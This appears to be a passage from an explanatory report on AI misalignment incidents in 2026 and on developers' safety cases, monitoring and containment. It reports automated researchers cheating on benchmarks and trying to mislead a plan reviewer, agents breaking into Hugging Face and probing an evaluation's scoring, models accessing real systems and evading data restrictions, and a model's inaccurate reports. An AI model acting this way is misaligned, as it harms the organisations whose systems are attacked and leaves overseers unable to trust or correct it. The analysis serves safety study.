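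Chen and colleagues found that the automated researchers themselves cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. In most of these, they reran the same method to try for a better score by chance, but in ten they built training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight they tried to mislead the program that reviewed their plans. None of the methods that the study reported came from cheating. The systems made little effort to hide their cheating, and an overseer with a stronger motive would be harder to catch.

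Even honest automated researchers could mislead people. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that their research may look convincing while containing systematic errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. Developers would then fail to align the next model and believe they had succeeded. Chen and colleagues reduced this danger by choosing failures that benchmarks can measure. No such benchmark exists for certifying that an agent is benign on inputs nobody has tried, so success on the ten failures is little evidence that automated researchers could do that.

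### Were the failures of 2026 malign?

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, which measures the abilities and risks of AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked.

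This fits the definition of a malign failure, because the agents coordinated and used their skill for an end that their overseers would have rejected. Calling the failure malign does not imply a lasting desire or a secret plan, just as it did not for the agent that followed the wrong partner between coloured spheres. Confusion may explain part of what the agents did, since the exercise called for hacking and they may have thought the target was part of it. But it would not explain why they investigated the scoring, which nobody had asked them to do.

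Four incidents with Claude models look more like benign failures. During cybersecurity evaluations, the models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the evaluators had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. A model that believed the evaluators was doing its assigned task under a false belief they had given it. That excuse does not apply to a model that noticed the systems were real and carried on, so the classification depends on what each model had worked out.

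Failures during internal use are harder to attribute to a mistaken belief about a test. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases in which Claude worked around restrictions on data or submitted a sensitive form it should have left alone. Anthropic judged these much less severe than the earlier incidents, with minimal real-world effects. However small the harm, a failure is malign in form if the agent deliberately gets around a known restriction to finish its task, but not if it misunderstands the restriction. By the same distinction, GPT-6.1 Astra's inaccurate reports would be benign failures if the model had merely lost track of what it had done.

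OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports a similar experience with a model trained for long tasks. Limited internal use revealed new kinds of failure that the company's tests before deployment had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built tests from the failures, improved the training and then restored limited access. This is a small version of Carlsmith's move from safe inputs to less safe ones, and the consequences of the missed failures still allowed OpenAI to try again.

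None of these failures was a catastrophe in the sense used here, because developers could correct the training afterwards. But they show that the models involved were not benign on every input. They are weaker evidence that benignness declines with capability, since newer models also have more access to tools and carry out far more work. An older model in the same position might have been equally disposed to misbehave but lacked the skill to succeed.

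### What developers claim in place of a guarantee

Developers do not claim that their models meet a worst-case guarantee. In 2024 Anthropic called it "probably infeasible" to guarantee mathematically that an AI system is safe in the real world, and proposed working towards safety cases instead. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Such an argument can combine tests, monitoring and limits on what a model can do, and ideally it bounds the probability of catastrophe.

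Published conclusions are usually less exact. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". A year earlier, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) described a related risk from that summer's models as "very low, but not fully negligible". Neither rating is a worst-case guarantee. The change in wording suggests somewhat more concern, although the two reports define the risk differently.

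The September rating relies on Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), which bases its conclusion on eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. This claim supports safety even if a model is malign, but it is likely to weaken as models improve. Another is that unknown and severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely. Anthropic bases this on experience with earlier models and with adversarially designed training, a review of how it trained the current models, and tests of those models. If these sources of evidence share a blind spot, together they are much less reassuring than they seem.

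Anthropic separately considers misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, as it would in an agent waiting for a trigger, and judges the expected harm to be low. It says this assessment could be wrong if, among other things, models are more aware of being evaluated than it believes, models change suddenly as they grow, or context-dependent misalignment is harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

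METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that their review was relatively lightweight and that they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They could check whether the argument followed from the evidence Anthropic gave them, but they could not examine the models to see whether that evidence was complete.

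OpenAI applies safety cases earlier, to the decision to continue a training run. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), it calls them an "aspirational north star" and concedes that new abilities make it hard for them to meet the standards of aviation or nuclear power. According to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines would have developers track how often models recognise that they are being tested, set thresholds that block further progress, and keep the models' reasoning hidden from automated graders. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and deployment would need separate arguments.

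Mowshowitz thought that full implementation would put developers far ahead of their current practice, but would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced intelligence. Among other changes, he wanted developers to count an incident whenever a model attempts something misaligned, even if a safeguard stops it. We can learn as much about whether an agent is benign from a blocked attack as from a successful one.

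OpenAI now relies heavily on containing its models. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) stated that during research the company "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". It keeps frontier training off the live internet and has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the sealed environment. It also monitors the models' activity. In August, Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that this monitoring would add an estimated 20 per cent to the computing used for the monitored work. These measures can limit the harm from a malign model, but they do not make it benign, and they work only as long as the model cannot defeat them. The Hugging Face attack led OpenAI to conclude that isolation alone is not enough.

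InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that around the start of December, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went further, arguing that people could lose control of even a fully aligned system if its abilities far exceeded what humans can understand. They proposed shared limits on capability, which a company could exceed only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. The test for passing the first limit would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. Christiano had hoped to amplify overseers so that they stayed ahead of agents, whereas this proposal would hold agents back until overseers catch up. It leaves open who would enforce the limits.
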